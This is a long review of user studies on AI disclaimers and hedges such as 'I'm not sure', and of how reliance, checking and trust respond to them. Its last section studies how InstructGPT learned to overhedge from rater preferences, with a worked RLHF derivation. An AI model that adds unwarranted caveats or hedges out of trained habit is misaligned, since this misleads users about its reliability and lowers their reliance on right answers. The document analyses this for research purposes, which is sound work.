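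These figures are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance, or its encouragement to designers to adopt them. Both groups did worse after using the tutor than before, so the figures suggest only that the disclaimer may have limited the decline. The tutor's help was poor on this question, so anything that made students rely on it less would have helped them lose fewer marks. The trial can't show whether the disclaimer would also have made them reject good advice.

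The students' comments suggest why asking people to check answers may achieve little even when they notice the request. Many complained that the tutor was inaccurate or inconsistent, but they wanted someone else to solve the problem. They asked for citations, links to the course material or a guarantee of accuracy, and one wanted an assurance that any mistakes would count against the tutor.

### Trust and intentions

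Several larger experiments measured what people thought or intended instead of what they did. They are useful mainly for showing whether people notice a disclaimer and whether stronger wording would help.

For *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 508 German adults in October 2023 and showed them a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer didn't significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitude to chatbots was much more closely related to both ratings. When asked whether they had been told anything about the chatbot's data sources, 55% of participants answered wrongly, so many of those who saw the disclaimer may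 have paid it little attention. But the results were much the same among those who answered correctly. All the chatbot's information was correct and nobody had to act on it, so the experiment can't show whether a disclaimer protects people from errors.

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, came a little closer to measuring whether people check answers. Between May and September 2025, they showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of AI answers about travel and sleep. Half the participants also saw source labels and a short panel under each answer. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader and recommended checking authoritative sources. These participants reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 versus 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but they were about as willing as the others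 to follow the AI's advice.

Participants could also open a section of source information on the survey page. Of those who had seen the labels and panel, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the interval for this difference just included no effect. Opening the section is also not the same as confirming an answer, and the source labels may have prompted participants to open it more than the reminder did. The answers contained no errors, so this trial also could not measure overreliance.

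Companies could respond to weak results by writing a fuller warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 500 people that compared a generic disclaimer with four longer messages about the risks of AI. Participants who received a longer message read it as a series of cards and rated the importance of each one. They trusted AI for health information 0.45 standard deviations less than people who saw only the generic disclaimer, and messages specific to health lowered trust further. But they felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Everyone saw at least the generic disclaimer, so the experiment can't show what effect it has on its own.

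The largest experiment tested banners that stayed on screen throughout a conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some people saw a banner that said only "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how much people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

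The stronger banners could still have had a small effect, since the intervals for people's belief that they were in the right included falls of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. The experiment also concerned flattery rather than factual mistakes, which may be easier to discount because they don't concern a person's view of themselves. Even so, in this large, preregistered test, a specific warning changed people's opinion of a chatbot more clearly than it changed the chatbot's influence on them.

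Blanchard and colleagues similarly concluded in June 2026 that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. That is a fair summary, although only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning or disclaimer. They see more promise in describing where an AI system tends to fail, because such descriptions direct people's attention to particular answers.

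### Use over days and weeks

No published study appears to have followed users of a fixed AI disclaimer over days or weeks. In the trials described above, people saw the disclaimer during a single session or assignment. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect of a static disclaimer may not last in long-term use, and research on habituation gives good reason to expect it to fade.

The closest evidence is about flags on particular answers. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. A browser extension sent each answer to a second AI model, which checked it for problems such as overconfidence or possibly invented facts. The extension only recorded these problems in the first week, then showed a coloured flag beneath the answer in the second. The second model detected a problem in about 44% of answers in both weeks.

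In the first week, with the flags hidden, 8.7% of participants' first messages after a problem answer asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot. In the second week, with the flags visible, 10.8% did. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%. The overall change within individuals was not statistically clear (p = .321), yet 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms.

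Some participants may have left the checking to the extension. In the second week, participants reported doing less of all five kinds of checking, such as looking at cited sources or comparing answers from different models, although only the drop in seeking other viewpoints was statistically clear. One said the extension made them more comfortable trusting answers it hadn't flagged.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the flags from other differences between the two weeks. The chat records also don't show whether people checked answers elsewhere. The researchers compared whole weeks, so their figures don't show whether people responded less to the flags as the days went by.

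## The "I'm not sure, but" experiment

Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a hedge appears on only some answers, so readers may assume there is a reason for it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's decisions in a preregistered experiment with 404 people in the United States.

Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, three of the four groups also saw an answer attributed to "AI system A", a fictional search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and included links to sources, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could follow the links, search the web or use any other resource.

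One group of 104 people saw the answers without hedges. Another 92 saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and 94 saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". In both hedge groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". The remaining 114 people answered without the AI.

The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong. On average, half of the answers were wrong, whether hedged or not. The hedges were therefore ritual caveats, although they read like real expressions of doubt. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 took them at face value and thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was avoiding liability or had to add a caveat to medical answers.

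### What the hedges changed

| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Reported using their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

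People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges. They also had less confidence in its answers and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction on all three measures, but these could be due to chance. Neither kind of hedge clearly changed people's confidence in their own final answers, the sources they used or the time they took.

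The people without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest. We can't infer much about AI search in general from this result, because this system was wrong half the time. First-person hedges only brought users back to roughly the accuracy they could have reached without the system.

### First-person and impersonal wording

Kim and colleagues cite earlier persuasion research that found first-person messages engage people more. Their participants' comments suggest another reason. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "I'm not sure" may therefore make people doubt the whole system, even its unhedged answers, while "It's not clear" may make them doubt only the answer it introduces.

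The results fit this explanation. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group followed it 56% of the time, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system in future, to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that chose first-person hedges for their clearer effect on reliance might therefore lose some users.

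But the experiment does not establish that first-person wording reduces reliance more than impersonal wording. The two hedged groups did not differ detectably in agreement or accuracy. When hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the same share of those that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's".

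### How much overreliance remained

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI answered correctly from those it answered wrongly. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who got one wrong after the AI got it wrong had given the same answer as the AI.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
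| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

The last row shows how often people gave the AI's answer without seeing it. When that answer was wrong, they matched it 35% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer without hedges raised this by about 32 percentage points. With first-person hedges, agreement with wrong answers averaged about 52%, or 17 points above the level without the AI. First-person hedges therefore removed about half of the overreliance, though this estimate is rough because the percentages come from separate statistical models.

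Hedges also reduced agreement with right answers. The first-person group as a whole agreed with right answers about as often as the group that saw no hedges. Within the first-person group, though, agreement was 3 points lower when a right answer had a hedge. For impersonal hedges, the drop was almost 12 points.

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 8 percentage points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that they improved people's judgment, because nearly everyone agreed with the right answers and few were close to changing their minds about them. Comparing odds accounts for this difference in initial agreement. First-person hedges cut the odds of agreeing by about 30% for both right and wrong answers, while impersonal hedges cut them by 73% for right answers and 47% for wrong ones. On this measure, the hedges made people more doubtful without making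 them better at telling good answers from bad, as one would expect of hedges placed at random.

When the AI is more accurate, it matters more that hedges make people less likely to agree with right answers. Suppose an assistant puts a first-person hedge on 100 randomly chosen answers, of which 10 are wrong, and people respond as they did in this experiment. They would follow about one fewer wrong answer and about three fewer right ones. With impersonal hedges, they would follow one or two fewer wrong answers and ten or eleven fewer right ones. Random first-person hedges would do more good than harm only if more than about 26% of the answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%.

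### Checking or only doubt

Some participants responded to hedges by checking the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 27% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance, but people spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. In written comments, 13 people said the AI's uncertainty had led them to search for themselves, and 11 said it had led them to use its links.

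However, recorded clicks on those links did not clearly increase. People said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%, though some may have counted reading the titles as using the source. The web searches were also self-reported, so the true increase in checking may be smaller than reported.

Doubt seems to have increased more than checking did. When the AI hedged in the first person, people reported using its answer 16 percentage points less often and searching 11 points more often. With an impersonal hedge, the changes were 17 and 8 points. People could name more than one source for each answer they gave, so the figures don't show exactly how many doubted the AI without checking.

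A small pilot found a much larger effect on checking. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six adults quiz questions with answers from a customised version of ChatGPT. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half of the citations were unrelated to the answer. Participants could not search the web but could click a button to see the source. They clicked it for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After looking, they adopted 58% of answers whose citation matched and 16% of those whose citation did not.

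Sohn and colleagues call these results preliminary, and some are hard to reconcile. The percentages imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly all the answers with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though they could not have known whether the citation matched. The researchers varied whether the answer was right separately from whether the citation matched, and they did not report how often people adopted right answers and wrong ones. The pilot therefore suggests that a hedge can prompt people to click on a source beside the answer, but it doesn't show that a hedge helps them reject errors.

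A larger experiment did not find that displaying uncertainty increases checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted the medical task for 192 people and recorded their link clicks and web searches. Three groups each saw a different display instead of hedges: a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was higher. A fourth group saw none of these.

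None of the displays made people check more, and the diagram made them check less. People who saw the diagram clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and no display detectably improved accuracy. A plain "I'm not sure" contains less information than a score or diagram, so it may not have the same effect, but the results show that telling people about uncertainty can lead them to check less.

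### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Checking helps only if it leads people to a better answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Across two rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

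The researchers then gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
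|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources improved people's judgment, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that drop in agreement with wrong answers. An assistant often follows "I'm not sure" with a fluent explanation, which may restore some of the confidence that the hedge took away. The experiment did not include hedges, so it didn't measure this effect.

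Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two groups. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

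Contradictions in the explanations also helped people notice errors and, unlike "I'm not sure", showed them what was wrong. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the contradictions arose by accident, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

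### Who checks

Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on their habits than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, a May 2026 preprint, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot and a web search button on the same page. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

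Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such a site, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. Visiting more of these sites did not predict accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflicted.

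If these habits are typical, people who always check gain little from a hedge, and those who never check may ignore it. But Yazan and colleagues did not test this, because they varied how warm the chatbot sounded, not whether it hedged. Hedges might still change what people do, because people were more likely to open a non-AI site when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, and a hedge might give them that impression. The sample may also be unusual, because most people quit the study when they learned they had to install the extension.

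### From one session to daily use

The experiment by Kim and colleagues lasted about 20 minutes, and each person in the hedged groups saw only four hedges. It shows that people notice a new hedge at the start of an answer and that it can change their decisions even when the hedge is unrelated to the answer's accuracy. The setting probably helped, because after every question the researchers asked participants how confident they were in the AI's answer, which reminded them to consider whether it was reliable. Nobody asks users this in ordinary use, and a hedge may not appear until the fourth paragraph of an answer.

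The experiment may understate the effect in other ways. The questions were not about participants' own health, and someone deciding whether to take a drug has more reason to act on a doubt. The AI's 50% error rate makes the results hard to apply to more accurate assistants.

The experiment also can't show whether the effect lasts. Participants saw only four hedged answers each, so they could hardly have discovered that the hedges were random. Someone who uses an assistant every day may see hundreds, so both habituation and false-alarm learning are possible. Testing whether people then stop responding to hedges would require many more rounds and a way for participants to find out which answers were wrong.

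## A trivia game where hedges tracked errors

The hedges in the medical experiment were random, so people couldn't use them to spot wrong answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested hedges that tracked errors. In late 2023, people in the United States played a trivia game in which an AI agent called Marvin named the capitals of countries. The researchers picked the hardest capitals on the quiz site Sporcle so that players would have to judge Marvin's answers by their wording.

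In each of 50 rounds, players saw a question, such as what the capital of Palau is, and an answer, such as "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud". They chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later, and then received feedback on their choice. Players who chose to look it up only pressed a button and never had to search.

| Player's choice | Marvin was right | Marvin was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the answer | +1 | −1 |
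| Look it up | 0 | 0 |

Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would end with zero points, as would a player who always looked them up. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it gains points only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Few players knew the capitals, so the way to score well was to notice which wording went with right answers.

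### Plain answers read as confident

Before the scored games, a separate group of 25 people saw 106 questions with only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's…". They said they would rely on 89% of replies that opened with an expression of certainty, 86% of those that opened with neutral wording, such as "The answer is…", and about 10% of those that opened with a hedge.

People therefore seem to treat a plain answer much like a confident one, which matters because models often answer plainly. When the researchers asked nine 2023 models ordinary multiple-choice questions, only 5% of the answers contained any wording about certainty.

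Between the extremes, people's willingness to rely on an answer varied widely with the phrase.

| Opening words | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It could be" | 8% |

With 25 people, one person's choice changes a percentage by four points, so small differences mean little. But "I think it's" split the group almost evenly, so it is a poor way to tell users whether to check an answer.

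Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) later repeated part of this test in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They showed similar trivia questions to 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, both in that language and in English. Participants relied on English strengtheners 66% of the time, well below the earlier 89%, and on plain answers even more often. The experiments used different phrases and kinds of participants, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have become warier.

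Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in everyday Japanese, so speakers may treat them partly as politeness. However, they also relied more often on answers with strengtheners in Japanese, so the result is not specific to hedges.

A phrase's meaning also depends on what else the system says. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play with two agents that answered the same questions. Both used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other otherwise sounded doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% of the time when the doubtful one did. They apparently took "pretty sure" as less confident than usual for the first agent and more confident than usual for the second. About 40% were willing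 to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

### Learning from accurate hedges

In the first scored game, Marvin used confident phrases only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. In the early rounds, the 25 players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, these figures were 99% and about 1%. Across the game, 97% of their choices were correct.

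Players already understood "I'm not sure" from ordinary conversation, so they had little to learn. The feedback mainly confirmed that Marvin used the phrase in the usual way, so players could act on it nearly every time.

### Five misleading answers

Two more groups of 25 played versions in which Marvin's wording was misleading for five answers in the first 20 rounds. It was overconfident with one group, using strengtheners for wrong answers, and underconfident with the other, hedging right ones. In the last 30 rounds, its wording matched the answers' accuracy again.

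| Marvin's early mistakes in wording | Correct choices, rounds with misleading answers | Correct choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident game, the players' score of 76% was about as good as the wording allowed. In those rounds, 66% of the confident answers were right, which implies that about ten were right and five wrong. Someone who relied on all 15 and looked up the five hedged answers would have made 15 correct choices out of 20, or 75%.

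The paper criticises these players for relying on 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right, and notes that they relied on 73% of the false ones. But under the scoring rules, relying on a confident answer gained about a third of a point on average, so a player who couldn't spot the false ones would have done best by relying on all of them.

The later rounds are better evidence of harm because following the wording in those rounds would have produced a perfect score. The underconfident group averaged fewer than one mistake in 30 rounds, compared with about four for the overconfident group.

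The paper also reports that people in the overconfident game relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in "the control setting". Its table gives nearly 10% for the control group, so the 3% probably comes from the game with accurate wording, where 7% early and 1% later would average to about that. The difference between 9% and 3% is roughly 30 choices across the whole group, and two players who often relied on hedged answers could have produced it.

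If the 9% also held in the later rounds, it would account for only about a third of the overconfident group's mistakes. The rest must have come from looking up confident answers that were right. So the more lasting effect was probably that people relied too little on good answers.

### Why false confidence did more lasting harm

The scoring doesn't explain the difference, because both mistakes leave the player one point worse off. Looking up an answer scores zero, so a player who relies on a confident wrong answer loses a point, and a player who looks up a hedged right answer misses the chance to gain one. But people tend to feel a loss more than a missed gain, and they may judge a speaker who was sure and wrong more harshly than one who was modest and right.

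Players in the underconfident game also learned that "I'm sure" was always right, so they could keep relying on it and look up everything else. Players in the overconfident game learned that any confident answer might be false, even though confident answers were still their only source of points.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier betting game. Players saw 60 answers to invented questions, each with the AI's confidence as a percentage, and bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right. After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores. That group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no misleading scores.

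Underconfidence did more harm here than in the Marvin game. After five right answers with low confidence scores, players earned 4.2 cents a round, close to the 4.0 cents earned after false confidence and below the 5.2 cents earned by players who saw neither. False confidence lowered bets more than underconfidence did.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. Players who saw five had nearly recovered their judgment by the last 20 rounds, when they were right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for players who saw none. But they were still more cautious about acting on the scores, betting an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. Confident errors in mathematics or trivia also lowered bets on the other subject, by about half as much as on the same subject.

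### How an error could change the meaning of a hedge

False confidence could affect hedges if people stop believing that the wording tells them anything. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, proposed a model of learning that makes this idea precise. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

log-odds that the person thinks the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

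Here *b* is baseline trust, which applies to every answer, and *w* is sensitivity, or how much the person's belief changes with the stated confidence. After each answer, the person adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the result was.

Suppose someone takes stated confidence at face value (*b* = 0, *w* = 1), and the AI gets an answer wrong after stating 90% confidence. If *b* and *w* both adjust at a rate of 0.1, *b* falls to −0.09 and *w* to 0.80. The person now gives the next answer stated with 90% confidence an 84% chance of being right, and the next one stated with 10% confidence a 14% chance. After one confident error, the person trusts confident answers less and doubtful ones more, as seemed to happen with Marvin.

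The model doesn't always predict this result. When Li and Steyvers fitted it to people who faced an overconfident AI, confident errors mostly lowered baseline trust and hardly changed sensitivity. With those rates, the same error would lower belief in the 10% answer to about 8%. So the model explains general caution better than it explains the extra reliance on Marvin's hedges, which may have been due to chance.

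Their experiment also limits how far the Marvin result applies. They had 200 people judge 50 answers from an AI. People saw only the AI's stated confidence and got feedback each time. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, and with an underconfident one, from 62% to 88%. In both cases, right answers still usually had higher confidence than wrong ones, so people could learn a new cut-off. Marvin's false answers used the same wording as its true ones, so no cut-off could separate them. Users can apparently correct for an assistant that always overstates its confidence, but have more trouble with one that sometimes sounds sure when it is wrong.

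People didn't always learn the pattern, even when it was consistent. When high confidence meant an answer was probably wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the rule, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

### Why the hedges did not wear off

Marvin's players became more likely to act on its hedges over 50 rounds, whereas the students who tested Android apps became less likely to obey an unchanging warning over three weeks, partly through habituation. The players had good reason to act on the hedges, because each one correctly identified a wrong answer, the game confirmed this immediately, and they lost no points for looking up the answer. They also had no other clue, while the students could install an app without reading the warning. The Marvin experiments didn't vary these conditions separately, so it's unclear which mattered most.

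Other experiments suggest that feedback matters. Jones and colleagues repeated their test of a consistently wrong assistant with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, 89% adopted the wrong assistant's answer, compared with 90% for an assistant that had always been right.

They then ran a larger experiment in which students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. At the end, the assistant argued against an answer that the student had confidently and correctly given. Among students who discussed the questions with the assistant and received feedback, 67% gave in if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students without feedback had accepted false claims less often than true ones in earlier conversations, but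 this didn't make them warier later of the assistant that had been wrong.

These assistants did not use hedges systematically, so the results concern what people learn about a source rather than about a phrase. But someone who never finds out which answers were wrong also can't tell whether an assistant's hedges are accurate. Users often ask about things they don't know, and the effects of bad advice about money or diet may take months to appear.

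Marvin's hedges were also easier to follow because players could look up answers without losing points. If they lost half a point for each lookup, they would do better to accept any answer with more than a 25% chance of being right. They should still look up Marvin's hedged answers, which were always wrong. But if hedged answers were right 40% of the time, players should accept them. A user who ignores a fairly accurate hedge may therefore have noticed it and decided that checking was too much work.

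### Small groups and perfect hedges

The Marvin figures probably overstate how well people use hedges. The researchers removed the bottom 20% of players by score to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but didn't learn the pattern. If the excluded players had made correct choices half the time, the average in the game with accurate wording would have been about 88% instead of 97%. Players also knew that their score didn't affect their pay, so they had less reason to be careful than someone acting on medical or financial advice.

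The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain why players relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones. Chance could more easily have affected the comparison between overconfidence and underconfidence. The choice of questions also matters, because people who know something about a subject can check an answer against what they know, and so may depend less on its wording than players who had never heard of Ngerulmud.

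A bigger limitation is that the hedges were perfectly accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested both perfect and realistic hedges with 210 people. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one, then judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong choices. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge on wrong choices only, participants accepted 36% of wrong choices and still 74% of right ones. The description accounts for some of that improvement.

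The researchers then placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, as a real assistant would have to. That uncertainty was a poor guide to errors. When a wrong choice was compared with a right one, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time. People still deferred to these hedges, but their decisions did not improve, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. Participants only judged recordings, so the experiment can't show whether people working with the AI would have learned to ignore its hedges.

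No published study appears to have repeated the Marvin game over days or weeks. The closest large follow-up, an experiment by Li and Steyvers, took a typical participant about nine minutes. It is unknown whether people would keep acting on accurate hedges after months of use, with little feedback and many other things to read.

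## InstructGPT and early ChatGPT: how hedging was learned

Real assistants learn to hedge in training, whereas researchers wrote the hedges in the Marvin game and chose which answers would include them. The main historical evidence on how assistants learned this comes from three documents about InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI published in 2022 and 2023. In them, the company links cautious or repetitive wording to training on human judgments. It published no counts of hedges, so its evidence for the link is what its researchers noticed and suspected.

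### What OpenAI suspected about InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For preference training, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

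While using InstructGPT, the researchers noticed that it could hedge too much. It sometimes answered a simple question by saying there was no single answer and then listing several, even when the context made one fairly clear. In their example, someone asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, because it depended on factors like the ball's weight and its distance from the pumpkin. It then listed likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They picked this prompt to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often InstructGPT overhedged.

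The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that raters had therefore favoured answers that hedged, that the reward model had learned this preference, and that this was partly why the model hedged too much. Their suspicion deserves some weight because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

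The InstructGPT researchers could have tested whether the reward model changed how often the model hedged. They had one version trained only on example answers and another trained further with the reward model, and could have counted hedges in both. The contractors recorded about a dozen features of each answer, such as invented facts and moral judgments, but not hedging. The closest measurement comes from a test of truthfulness in which the researchers told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. InstructGPT tended to withhold an answer rather than state a falsehood confidently, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The test measured how well the models obeyed an instruction to be cautious, so it doesn't show how often they hedged without one.

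The rating instructions that Ouyang and colleagues printed do not settle the matter either. They come from the final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but raters put helpfulness first during training. The instructions contain no request to reward humility, and one passage discourages empty hedging with the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. According to that passage, the answer should reject the premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear".

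*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post, corrects a widespread belief from this period about text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had not trained it with reinforcement learning on human preferences. The post's author had spent months telling dozens of people that such training caused the model's odd behaviour, including unfounded confidence in very specific outcomes, and nobody had objected.

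### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Even if raters favoured caveats only slightly, training could have produced a strong habit. The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers is the log-odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that raters choose the version with a caveat 57% of the time when two answers are otherwise alike. An accurate reward model would then learn this difference:

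reward gap = ln(0.57 ÷ 0.43) ≈ 0.282

The next stage of training does not maximise reward alone. It also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which for InstructGPT was the version trained on example answers. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. Leaving aside an extra term that InstructGPT's developers added, the training maximises the average value of:

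reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability of the answer)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The odds of a caveat are the share of answers with it divided by the share without it. Ideal training multiplies these odds by exp(reward gap ÷ β). If the starting model adds the caveat to 20% of answers, the odds are 0.25. With a reward gap of about 0.282 and β at 0.05, the multiplier is about 281. This raises the odds to about 70, which means about 99% of answers carry the caveat.

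| Share of choices favouring the caveat | β | Answers with a caveat before training | Answers with a caveat after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.1 | 20% | 81% |
| 57% | 0.05 | 20% | 99% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 20% | 65% |
| 43% | 0.1 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 43% | 0.05 | 20% | 0.1% |

A small preference has such a large effect because the penalty for a consistent habit is small. If 57% of raters prefer the caveat, adding it to every answer instead of a fifth of them raises the average reward by about 0.23, while the penalty is only about 0.08 with β at 0.05. The caveat therefore ends up in nearly all answers, though it would disappear almost completely if raters slightly disliked it.

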